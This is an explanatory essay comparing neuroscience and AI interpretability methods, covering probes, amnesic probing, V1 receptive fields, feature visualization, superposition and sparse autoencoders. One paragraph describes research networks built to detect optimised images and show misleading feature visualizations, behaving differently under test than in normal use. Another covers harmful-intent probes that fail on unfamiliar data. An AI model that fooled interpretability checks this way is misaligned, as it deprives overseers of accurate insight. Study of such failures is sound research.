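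In an artificial network, researchers can make a variable useless for the task and then test whether the network encodes it anyway. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their training data, a property such as tense was always the same in both sentences, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the networks' activations. Much of this information came from the word vectors with which training had started. In further tests with artificial data, probes decoded properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise.

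### A worked example

A tiny network shows how all this can happen. Let *x* and *y* be two properties of an input, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose they agree on 95% of inputs, which gives them a correlation of 0.9. The network has two units, A and B. Unit A copies *x*, unit B copies *y*, and the output is

output = 0 × A + 1 × B = *y*

Unit A tracks *x* perfectly but doesn't affect the output, because its outgoing weight is zero. A probe for *x* will put its weight on A and decode *x* without error. A also has a perfect tuning curve for *x*, and its activity predicts the output on 95% of inputs. This is about the strongest evidence for a mechanism that recordings alone can provide, yet flipping A while holding B fixed leaves the output unchanged. A correlates with the output only because *x* and *y* occur together in the inputs.

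The probe would be accurate even without unit A. It could read *y* from unit B and use that value as its prediction for *x*, which would be correct 95% of the time. So a successful probe for *x* may be reading *x* itself or only a variable correlated with it.

Testing the network on inputs where *x* and *y* are independent solves part of this problem. The correlation between A and the output falls to zero, and a probe given only B drops to chance. But a probe given A remains perfect, because A does carry *x*. However accurate the probe is, its accuracy can't show whether anything downstream uses A.

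### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Two proposals from 2019 and 2021 address different parts of the problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a probe may learn the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. If the activations identify each word, a sufficiently flexible probe can simply memorise that "cat" is a noun. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang give each word a random label and keep that label fixed wherever the word occurs. They train the same kind of probe on the random labels and compare:

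probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising, so if the difference is small, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

Hewitt and Liang applied this control to ELMo, an early language model. Probes with an extra layer of their own were about as accurate as linear ones at labelling parts of speech, but much better at learning the random labels. The control also affected which layer seemed to be responsible, since probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but considerably more selective on its second. A control task tests whether the information comes from the network, but not whether the network uses it. In the worked example,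 a linear probe for *x* would pass this test easily, because *x* is plainly there in unit A.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, test use by deleting the information. They first train a linear probe for a property and take the direction **w** it has learned, scaled to length one. From every activation vector they then subtract the part that lies along this direction:

**h**′ = **h** − (**w** · **h**) **w**

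The property may still be readable from another direction, so they train a new probe on the edited activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common answer. They then let the model continue from the edited activations. If its predictions get worse, that is evidence that it was using the property.

Deleting many directions may damage performance whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. They also supplied the correct value of the property separately and retrained the later layers to see whether performance recovered. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, the accuracy of an ordinary probe for a grammatical property was a poor guide to how much deleting that property hurt the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues cite this as evidence for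 distinguishing information a network represents from information it uses in its computation.

Amnesic probing gives the right answer in the worked example as it stands. The probe for *x* uses only unit A, and deleting A's activity leaves the output alone. But suppose A is a slightly noisy copy of *x*, with noise of variance 0.19 (the variance of *x* itself is 1). Now B also helps to predict *x*, because *y* usually agrees with it. A probe fitted by least squares makes this prediction:

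estimate of *x* = 0.50 × A + 0.45 × B

Deleting this direction removes much of *y* along with *x*. The output still depends only on unit B, but the output's correlation with *y* falls from 1 to 0.32. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had been using *x*. Supplying *x* again and retraining would not expose the mistake, because *x* predicts *y* so well that the network would recover most of its performance.

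The error disappears if the researcher fits the probe on inputs where *x* and *y* are independent. B then doesn't help the probe predict *x*, and deleting the probe's direction does not impair the network. But the researcher must first suspect *y* and find or construct inputs that separate it from *x*. This is easy with two invented variables and much harder with, say, the truth of a sentence and how often people repeat it.

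### Strong signals and weak ones

Researchers often look first at whatever varies most in the recorded activity, assuming that a large signal is an important one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to compute several features of the same input, each with a similar role in the task. The networks learned all the features equally well but represented some much more strongly than others. Features that were simpler to compute, or that a network had learned earlier, tended to take up more of its activity. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier in a sequence also tended to take up more.

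It is easy to see how a weak signal can matter just as much as a strong one. Let *s* be a simple feature and *c* a complicated one, independent of each other and each equal to +1 or −1. Suppose the network represents them along two perpendicular directions **u** and **v** of length one:

**h** = 10*s* **u** + *c* **v**

The simple feature accounts for 100/101 (about 99%) of the variance. But the next layer can multiply the activity along **u** by 0.1 and the activity along **v** by 1 to recover both features perfectly. If the task needs both, losing either is equally bad. A researcher who summarises the activity by its largest component would see only *s*, and in a noisy brain recording *c* might be impossible to find.

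Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, show that this distorts several standard analyses, including regression and methods that compare a model's activity with a brain's. Two systems may look very similar because they share a few simple features, even if they differ in the complicated ones on which much of their behaviour depends. (How far real brains have the same bias is unclear, since the experiments were on artificial networks.)

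They illustrate the extreme case with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A computer can add two such numbers and return the correct encrypted sum, although nobody without the key can practically decode the inputs or the sum from its memory. Brains and language models presumably don't encrypt their activity, but the example shows that a system can depend entirely on a variable that every available probe fails to find. A failed probe, like a successful one, therefore doesn't settle whether a network uses a variable.

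## Do results from artificial stimuli hold on natural inputs?

The probe for *x* in the two-unit network went wrong because *x* and *y* usually agreed, and it worked once the inputs varied them independently. Experimenters who design their inputs can vary features independently from the start, which is one reason vision scientists show animals spots, bars, gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) and flickering noise. But a description of a neuron that holds for gratings may not hold for the natural scenes animals normally see. Neuroscientists have debated this mainly for the primary visual cortex, V1.

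### Estimating a neuron's filter

The basic model of a V1 neuron is the linear-nonlinear model:

*r* = *g*(**k** · **s**)

Here **s** lists the brightness of each pixel relative to its average, and **k**, called the filter or linear receptive field, gives each pixel a weight. The function *g* turns the weighted sum into a firing rate, for example by replacing negative values with zero. An artificial unit does nearly the same calculation, but the experimenter can't look up a neuron's weights.

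To estimate **k**, the experimenter shows the animal many random images and averages those that came just before a spike. A pixel that excites the neuron will tend to be bright in this spike-triggered average, and a pixel that has no effect should average to zero. This works if the pixels vary independently and follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). If they are Gaussian but correlated, the average is instead proportional to **Ck**, where **C** is the table of covariances between pixels.

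Take two pixels with variance 1 and correlation *p*, and a neuron that uses only the first, so that **k** = (1, 0). The raw estimate is then proportional to

**Ck** = (1 × 1 + *p* × 0, *p* × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, *p*)

The second pixel gets a weight because it tends to be bright when the first one is. Multiplying by the inverse of **C** removes the error:

**C**⁻¹(1, *p*) = (1 − *p*², *p* − *p*) / (1 − *p*²) = (1, 0)

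The correction needs a lot of data when the correlation is strong. If *p* is 0.95, the two pixels rarely differ, and estimating the difference between their weights takes roughly 20 times as many spikes as it would with independent pixels. Neighbouring points in natural images are strongly correlated, so the correction amplifies noise in the fine detail of the filter. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) describes a cat study that corrected only the coarser detail for this reason. The choice of cutoff directly affected the width of the stripes each cell seemed to prefer.

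Other failures don't go away with more data. Some V1 neurons, called complex cells, respond equally to light and dark bars, so the images before their spikes cancel out when averaged. Natural images also aren't Gaussian, so correcting for their correlations can still give the wrong weights. Suppose an animal sees only three images, all equally often: (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −2). The second pixel is bright whenever the first differs from its average, but the two are uncorrelated. A neuron that responds with max(*s*₁, 0), where *s*₁ is the first pixel's value, fires only for the first image, so its spike-triggered average is (1, 1). With no correlation to remove, the correction divides each weight by its pixel's variance (2/3 and 2). This leaves weights in the ratio 3 to 1, though the second pixel should have zero weight.

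Worse, the filter (0.75, 0.25) predicts the neuron's response to all three images perfectly, so no analysis of these responses could expose the error. An artificial image that brightens only the second pixel, (0, 1), would expose it, because the neuron stays silent while the wrong model predicts a response of 0.25. Real photographs contain similar dependencies, since patches with strong contrast, whether light or dark, often lie next to each other.

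### V1 in natural scenes

David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques and compared models fitted to three stimuli. These were a movie that imitated what a neuron receives while the animal looks around a still scene, a rapid series of random gratings, and an equally rapid series of natural images. The third stimulus let them separate the effect of natural spatial structure from that of natural timing.

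A model fitted to one kind of stimulus predicted responses to that kind better than responses to the others. According to Jack Gallant in the review by Carandini and colleagues, the patterns that excited each cell stayed much the same, while the patterns that inhibited it changed in complex ways. Timing made the largest difference. Even the best models of this type predicted only about 20% of the variance in responses to natural movies. Some of the rest was noise that no model could predict, because a neuron's response varies each time the same movie is shown. David and Gallant later measured this noise and found that a related model explained about 40% of the explainable variance. In V4, a later visual area, the figure was about 10% in Gallant's unpublished data.

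Some conclusions from artificial stimuli hold on natural inputs. Filters estimated from natural images for complex cells in cats predicted preferred orientations that were on average within 3.6 degrees of those measured with gratings. In ferrets, the photograph that excited one simple cell most had a light-dark border close to where the cell's filter predicted, but with the light and dark sides swapped. So gratings seem to be a good guide to which patterns excite a V1 neuron, but a much poorer guide to how strongly it will respond at a given moment in a natural scene.

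A model fitted to one artificial stimulus can also fail on another. A linear-nonlinear model of a retinal cell explained 81% of the variance in the cell's responses to new flickering noise, but only at the contrast used to fit the model. At higher contrast the cell becomes less sensitive and responds to a shorter stretch of the past. Sharpee and Victor (2008), in *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry*, point out that a neuron's apparent receptive field depends on the statistics of the stimuli. The neuron may adapt, or its response may be fixed but complicated, so that the simple model that best approximates it differs between conditions. A new filter for natural scenes is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has changed what it computes.

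### How much of V1 is missing?

Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to put a number on the field's ignorance in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005). Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, an earlier talk, shows how they estimated the proportion of neurons that researchers had properly sampled. He thinks electrode studies miss 5–10% of V1 neurons because their spikes are small, another 5–10% because they don't respond visibly to stimuli, and 50–60% because they rarely fire. Allowing for overlap, this leaves about 40%. Models explain 30–40% of the response variance of the neurons that researchers do study, so

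share of V1 explained ≈ 0.40 × (0.30 to 0.40) = 0.12 to 0.16

or about 85% unexplained.

The largest number in this estimate comes from low firing rates. Estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that cortical neurons in primates average less than one spike per second. If rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one spike per second, an experimenter who overlooks every neuron below that mean will find only 37% of the population, and those neurons will average two spikes per second.

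The estimate is rough, since it multiplies a share of neurons by a share of variance and counts the neurons the field has missed as entirely unexplained. If those neurons behaved like the others, the unexplained share would fall to 60–70%.

The Allen Brain Observatory later surveyed visual neurons without selecting responsive ones. Saskia de Vries and colleagues (2020) imaged nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 243 mice while the mice watched gratings, noise, photographs and film clips. They sorted the neurons into classes, most of which responded to particular kinds of stimuli, but the largest class responded reliably to none. This class resembles the population Olshausen worried about, although the neurons were in mice rather than macaques, and the imaging method can miss isolated spikes. The survey also shows that adding photographs and films to an experiment is not enough to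 explain the neurons in this class.

### In defence of artificial stimuli

Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, accept that a model of V1 must eventually predict responses to natural scenes, but they object to using those scenes to build the model. Features of natural images are correlated, so the experimenter can't easily tell whether a given feature caused a spike or merely tends to accompany the cause. Correcting for these correlations requires an assumption about what the neuron computes, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out. The three-image example above is a small case of this problem.

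Rust and Movshon also think the predictions were poor because the models were outdated, rather than because V1 is deeply mysterious. The models were variants of one from about 1985, and lacked mechanisms that physiologists had already found. Neurons adjust their sensitivity to brightness and contrast, adapt to recent stimulation, and respond less when certain patterns appear just outside their receptive fields. Physiologists discovered all these mechanisms with bars, gratings and similar stimuli, not with natural images. If a model that included them still failed on natural scenes, Rust and Movshon argue, researchers would have to go back to stimuli designed to test specific hypotheses to find out what was missing.

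This is a strong argument about how to identify a mechanism, but a less convincing defence of how well the field understood V1. Rust and Movshon write that nobody had found a V1 response to natural stimuli that the newer model couldn't capture, but they concede that nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single cell, so the whole model hadn't been tested.

Olshausen replies that experimenters can test only a tiny sample of possible images. An image patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, more than 10¹⁰⁰, and a nonlinear neuron's responses to simple patterns don't guarantee how it will respond to combinations of them. He thinks the nonlinearities that matter for vision are most likely to appear in scenes like those in which vision evolved. In Carandini and colleagues, he adds that V1 models need more than adjusting, because they miss some responses to natural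 movies entirely. By contrast, in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to V1, a linear model predicts nearly every response, and its errors are mostly in the size of the response. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, likewise argue that understanding vision requires knowing how neurons respond to natural stimuli.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rust and Movshon accept natural stimuli for exploring areas where nobody knows what to test, and both sides use natural scenes as the final test. But passing that test isn't enough. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* reports that models fitted to large collections of natural images can misrepresent basic visual effects such as masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Experiments with artificial stimuli led to a correction, and the corrected model still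 did well on the natural images.

A newer approach uses responses to natural images to design artificial ones. Edgar Walker and colleagues (2019) trained an artificial network to predict how thousands of neurons in mouse V1 respond to natural images, used it to synthesise the image predicted to excite each neuron most, and showed these images to the same mice. The synthesised images excited the neurons more than control images did. Many contained corners, checkerboards and other details, unlike the smooth striped patches that textbooks describe as the best stimulus for a V1 neuron. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo (2019) used a similar method in macaque V4 and made neurons fire faster than they had in response to natural images. These are impressive tests of the predictive models, because the models had to predict responses to images unlike any in their training data. But the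 results concern the extremes of a neuron's response, which it may seldom or never reach in ordinary life.

### Feature visualization

The same procedure works on an artificial network without any need for a predictive model, since the network itself is available. Feature visualization starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter a unit's activation, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises it. Repeating this many times approximately solves

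**x*** = argmax [*a*(**x**) − λ*R*(**x**)]

where *a*(**x**) is the activation for image **x** and *R*(**x**) is a penalty for unwanted patterns. Without penalties or similar constraints, the result usually looks like noise. The constraints make the pictures easier to interpret, but people choose them, so a beautiful picture partly reflects the method.

Optimisation is appealing because it changes only what affects the unit. In the three-image example, the image (1, 1) activates the neuron most, which makes both pixels look important. Optimisation would not change the second pixel, because that pixel has no effect on the neuron.

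Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images help people predict how a network responds to photographs. Participants saw nine synthetic images that strongly activated a feature map (a set of copies of one unit at different positions) in InceptionV1, and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When photographs replaced the synthetic images, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. With only one strongly activating image, they were right 65% of the time for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and hand-picked feature maps were not significantly easier than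 random ones.

So the synthetic images were informative, but less so than photographs, a simpler alternative. The main experiment had only ten participants, though a second with 23 gave similar results. The task also favoured both methods, because each pair contrasted a photograph with very high activation and one with very low activation. More importantly, the task measured how well people predict responses to photographs. Someone who believed that both pixels mattered in the three-image example would get a perfect score on such a test. Photographs may therefore do better partly because they show what usually accompanies the true cause of the unit's response, which helps people predict the response but not find the mechanism.

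Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a similar task on nine vision models and collected more than 130,000 responses. Larger models, and models trained on more images, were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some recent ones were harder. A polysemantic unit, such as one that seems to respond to both cats and cars, is also hard to interpret because a single optimised picture may show only one of the things it responds to.

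Robert Geirhos and colleagues questioned whether feature visualizations, which are images optimised to maximise a unit's activation, necessarily reflect how a network normally operates. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), they built networks with a small added circuit that could tell optimised images from natural ones. A unit responded to natural images as before, but its feature visualization showed an arbitrary picture that the researchers had chosen. The network therefore behaved differently under test than in normal use. They also found a milder version of the problem in ordinary networks, whose layers processed optimised images very differently from photographs. A feature visualization can therefore correctly show what maximises a unit's activation but mislead researchers about how the unit responds to photographs.

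### Labels that change with the corpus

Natural examples also have a weakness, because what a unit appears to detect can depend on which collection of text the examples come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, searched questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels for the sentences that most strongly activated units in BERT's final layer. On Quora, unit 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. Its top sentences from the novels described people taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

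Unit 221 was not unusual, since the average unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Pairs of annotators agreed that the top ten sentences shared a pattern for 80% of the units they examined, compared with 14% of random sets of ten. Random directions in BERT's activity produced patterns about as often (82%) as single units did, so a pattern in a unit's top sentences is poor evidence that the unit has a special meaning.

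Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT producing similar activity for similar sentences and for sentences from the same collection. The most extreme sentences along almost any direction will therefore often be close together and have something in common, but each collection has a different group of sentences there. The annotators' imagination also contributed, with one finding an average of 1.6 patterns per direction and another 0.56.

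How strongly a unit's top sentences activate it also depends on the collection they come from. The range of a unit's ten highest activations in one collection overlapped with the range in another only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection activated the unit less than every top sentence from the other.

Some of BERT's directions do have a more stable meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. In any one collection, 23–30% of unit–word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent. A researcher with only one collection could not have told these pairs from the rest.

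An obvious remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies units that promote one particular next word, using examples from The Pile, a large mixture of texts. It argues that such units are less likely to change their apparent meaning, and notes that each set of top examples came from at least two parts of the mixture, though two is a small number. It also acknowledges that the illusion could return if a unit's strongest responses all came from one kind of text. The focus on output seems to me a more useful safeguard than the mixture, because the word a unit promotes depends largely on its outgoing weights, which don't change with the corpus.

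Template prompts carry a similar risk. Suppose a researcher studies how a model recalls capitals using a thousand prompts of the form "The capital of France is". The country is always the fourth word, so an attention head that attends to countries behaves the same as one that attends to the fourth position. To tell them apart, the researcher would need prompts that put the country elsewhere, such as "France has its capital in", rather than more prompts from the same template.

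Recent work has found this kind of failure in some probes but not others. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes did poorly on requests from unfamiliar datasets, and controlled experiments showed that they had learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions instead of harmfulness. In a 2025 progress report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described an ordinary linear probe for harmful intent that transferred well to new datasets. Probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features fitted the training data but transferred less well, a difference that testing on one dataset would not have revealed.

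### Combining control with natural structure

Testing a unit on a collection of natural inputs shows how it behaves in the conditions that the collection covers, but can't separate the effects of properties that always occur together there. Artificial inputs can separate those effects, but they don't show how much each property matters in ordinary operation. Some experiments get part of both advantages by building artificial inputs from the statistics of natural ones.

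In the method described in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, researchers pass a photograph of a texture, such as bark or gravel, through a simulated population of V1 cells and measure how the cells' outputs vary together. They then adjust random noise until it has the same statistics. For comparison, they make a second image that matches only the photograph's mixture of coarse and fine detail at each orientation. According to *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, the two kinds of image drive V1 neurons equally on average, but neurons in V2, the next visual area, respond more strongly to the first. With photographs alone, researchers could not have linked this difference to the higher-order statistics that only the first kind of image preserves, and gratings don't contain those statistics.

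An interpretability researcher could treat sentences the same way. To test whether unit 221 responds to dates, they could take its top sentences from several collections, remove or replace only the dates, and add dates to sentences that lack them. If the activation fell when dates were removed or replaced and rose when they were added, in all the collections, that would be much stronger evidence for the label than a list of ten examples. The researcher would still need to check the edited sentences, because an awkward edit can make a sentence unusual in ways that also affect the unit.

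## Should explanations be about neurons, populations or learned features?

Testing a label for unit 221 with edited sentences assumes that a single unit is the right thing to label, and it may not be. Random directions in BERT's activity showed patterns about as often as single units did, and CLIP can often recognise San Francisco without any known San Francisco unit. Researchers can instead describe what many units do together, or train a second network to look for features that are a better basis for explanation than units.

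### Reading a movement from many neurons

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys that reached from a central point towards targets in three-dimensional space. A typical neuron fired fastest for reaches in one direction, its preferred direction, and gradually more slowly for directions further away. In a flat plane, this tuning is roughly

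*r*ᵢ = *b* + *a* cos(θ − θᵢ)

where θ is the direction of the reach, θᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction, *b* is its baseline rate and *a* is the size of its response. Such broad tuning can't specify a direction. A neuron that prefers 0° fires equally for reaches at 30° and −30°, and only slightly less than it does for a reach at 0°.

The population does much better. Georgopoulos and colleagues gave each neuron an arrow **c**ᵢ of length one in its preferred direction, multiplied the arrow by the change in the neuron's firing rate, and added up the results to get the population vector:

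**P** = Σ (*r*ᵢ − *b*) **c**ᵢ

Suppose four neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, with a baseline of 20 spikes per second and *a* = 10. For a reach at 30°, they fire at 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15. The sum is (17.3, 10), which points at exactly 30°. In the monkeys, the population vector also pointed close to the direction of movement.

The simple sum works best when preferred directions are evenly spread. With a second neuron that prefers 0°, the arrow in the example would point at 21°. A fitted decoder can correct for this, but like any decoder it doesn't show what the brain does with the activity. Emanuel Todorov argued in 2000 that population vectors would also point along the movement if the neurons simply drove muscles. So the experiment shows that the population carries precise information about direction, but not that the motor cortex controls the arm by specifying a direction.

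### Mixed selectivity

The neurons in this example are fairly easy to describe because each has a preferred direction. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and short-term memory, are much harder. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from 237 prefrontal neurons in monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence. In one kind of test, they then judged whether a new sequence matched the original, and in the other, they reproduced the original by looking at the objects in order. With 12 possible sequences and two kinds of test, there were 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular object in only one kind of test.

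To see how much the population depended on neurons with simple preferences, the researchers altered the data so that no neuron's average firing rate differed between the two tests. They could still decode the test from the population, and their accuracy increased as they included more neurons.

For example, suppose neuron 1 fires for object A in the recall test and object B in the recognition test, while neuron 2 fires for object A in either test. Neither neuron's average rate depends on the test. But if both fire, the test must be recall with object A, and if only neuron 1 fires, it must be recognition with object B. A decoder can first identify the combination and then look up the test. A single weighted sum wouldn't be enough, because its average would also be the same in both tests.

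Mixed responses can also make a downstream neuron's job easier. Let *a* = ±1 stand for the object and *b* = ±1 for the test, and suppose the animal should look left when the two agree and right when they differ. A linear readout from one neuron for *a* and one for *b* computes

*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*

and chooses left if the result is positive. It needs *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* > 0 and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *c* > 0 for the two cases that agree, which together require *c* > 0. The two cases that differ require *c* < 0 by the same reasoning, so no weights work. Adding a neuron that responds to *a* + *b* doesn't help, because the readout could already compute that sum. A neuron that responds to the product *ab* solves the problem immediately.

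The product neuron adds a dimension. The dimensionality of a set of activity patterns is the number of independent directions they span. If the patterns for 24 conditions have the highest possible dimensionality, a linear readout can sort the conditions into two groups in all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible ways. Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality from the number of such sortings that a linear classifier could perform. Dimensionality was close to the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made mistakes, although the researchers could still decode which objects the monkeys had seen. This link to behaviour is better evidence than decodability alone, though it doesn't establish that lower dimensionality caused the mistakes.

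High dimensionality can also make a readout generalise worse. Suppose a readout learns to report *a* using only trials where *b* = 1. On those trials the neurons for *a* and *ab* respond identically, so the readout may give each a weight of 0.5. When *b* = −1, their contributions cancel and the readout can't report *a*. Without the *ab* neuron, it would have generalised correctly.

### Does it matter which neuron does what?

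David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) describe this disagreement in *Two views on the cognitive brain*. In what they call the Sherringtonian view, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, cognition results from specific neurons transforming signals and passing them along specific connections. In the Hopfieldian view, after the physicist John Hopfield, cognition results from transformations of activity in a space defined by the whole population of neurons, and which neurons are involved is secondary. They favour the Hopfieldian view for cognition. A reflex arc is easy to explain neuron by neuron, but they doubt that thought can be explained this way.

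Mathematics partly settles this disagreement for artificial networks. Rotating a population's activity replaces each unit's activation with a weighted mixture of all the old ones. This changes every tuning curve, but the distances between activity patterns stay the same and a linear decoder works as well as before. Whether the original units were special therefore depends on what the network does with their activations.

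Each component that takes input from a transformer's residual stream starts by computing weighted sums of the stream's entries. Rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to compensate therefore gives the same model, apart from some details of normalisation, so the individual entries have no special status. In a feed-forward layer, each unit applies a nonlinear function to its own total, and rotating the totals first would change the computation. These units are therefore real parts of the mechanism, even if it is hard to describe what they respond to.

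### Superposition

Polysemantic units in artificial networks look a lot like neurons with mixed selectivity, but superposition explains them differently. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a network that compresses a list of features **x** into fewer numbers **h** and then tries to recover them:

**h** = *W***x**

**x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

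ReLU turns negative values into zero. When features were often present, the trained network stored only as many features as **h** had dimensions. When features were rare, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, often arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120° apart, and **b** is zero. The dot product of any two different directions is cos 120° = −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, then **h** = (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU sets the negative interference terms to zero, so the network correctly returns (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are both present with value 1, they interfere with each other and the network returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). If all three are present with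 value 1, their directions cancel and the network returns (0, 0, 0).

So this arrangement pays off only if features seldom occur together. Suppose each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error is then about 0.00015, against 0.01 for storing two features perfectly and always returning zero for the third. If each feature is present on half of all inputs, the triangle does worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.50. (Larger networks have more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.)

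An experimenter who recorded the first of the two hidden units would see a response of 1 to one feature and −0.5 to each of the others, and might report mixed selectivity. But this mixture is an unwanted side effect of storing more features than there are units. In the prefrontal recordings, three variables (first object, second object and kind of test) produce activity in many dimensions, and the mixing gives readouts combinations they can use. Presenting one feature at a time can't distinguish the two explanations, but presenting two together can. In the toy network, the response of **h** to two features is the sum of its responses to each, whereas a neuron like *ab* responds to the combination itself. Adding units could also help distinguish the explanations, because superposition should become less common but nonlinear mixing would remain useful.

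### Unmixing the features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It rewrites an activity pattern **h** as a list of feature strengths **f**, usually much longer than **h**, and then reconstructs the original:

**f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ)

**ĥ** = *W*_d **f** + **b**_d

loss = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term in the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature strength, so training favours reconstructing each pattern from few features. An SAE trained on the triangle network's activity could learn one feature for each of the three directions, even though no single unit matches any of them.

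In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to a small language model with 512 feed-forward units. They found features, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as text), and many of these features were much easier to interpret than single units. Later work extended the method to large commercial models.

The penalty also introduces errors. If a feature of strength 1 is present alone, the SAE minimises (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which gives *f* = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Later designs reduce this shrinkage, but a more serious problem is that the description with the lowest penalty need not match the network's own variables. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "red" and "car", both active with strength 1. Listing them separately adds 2 to the total feature strength. A single "red car" feature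 along the diagonal reconstructs the same activity with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). An SAE with spare features can therefore lower the penalty by adding "red car", even if the network never treats red cars as a special category.

The features therefore depend on the size of the dictionary, which is the set of features the SAE can learn. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, decomposed SAE features with a further SAE. A feature for Einstein split into features for scientist, Germany and famous person. They also found that larger dictionaries contained information missing from smaller ones, so neither size gave a complete list of basic parts.

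Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the 131,000 features were shared between seeds. The other features may still describe something real, but an explanation that depends on one of them might have been different with another seed. SAEs trained on networks with random weights also find features that look meaningful.

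The features' labels were often less precise than they first appeared. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide from Astral Codex Ten.

SAEs also disappointed in practical use. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that its SAE probes for harmful intent transferred less well than an ordinary probe. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. In 2025 the team gave SAE research lower priority, though it still considered SAEs useful for exploring data. The probe comparison tested detection, where the researchers already knew what they wanted to find and had labelled examples. It is weaker evidence against using SAEs to discover something nobody thought to label.

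### When a feature isn't a direction

SAEs assume that each feature is a direction, with a strength that rises or falls. Some variables have a different shape. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0, day *k* lies near

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

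Moving two days ahead then means rotating by about 103°, including from Saturday to Monday. The first coordinate alone doesn't identify the day, because some days share the same value, such as Tuesday and Sunday. When the researchers changed the activity within the circle while models did calendar arithmetic, the answers changed accordingly, which indicates that the models used the circle to produce them.

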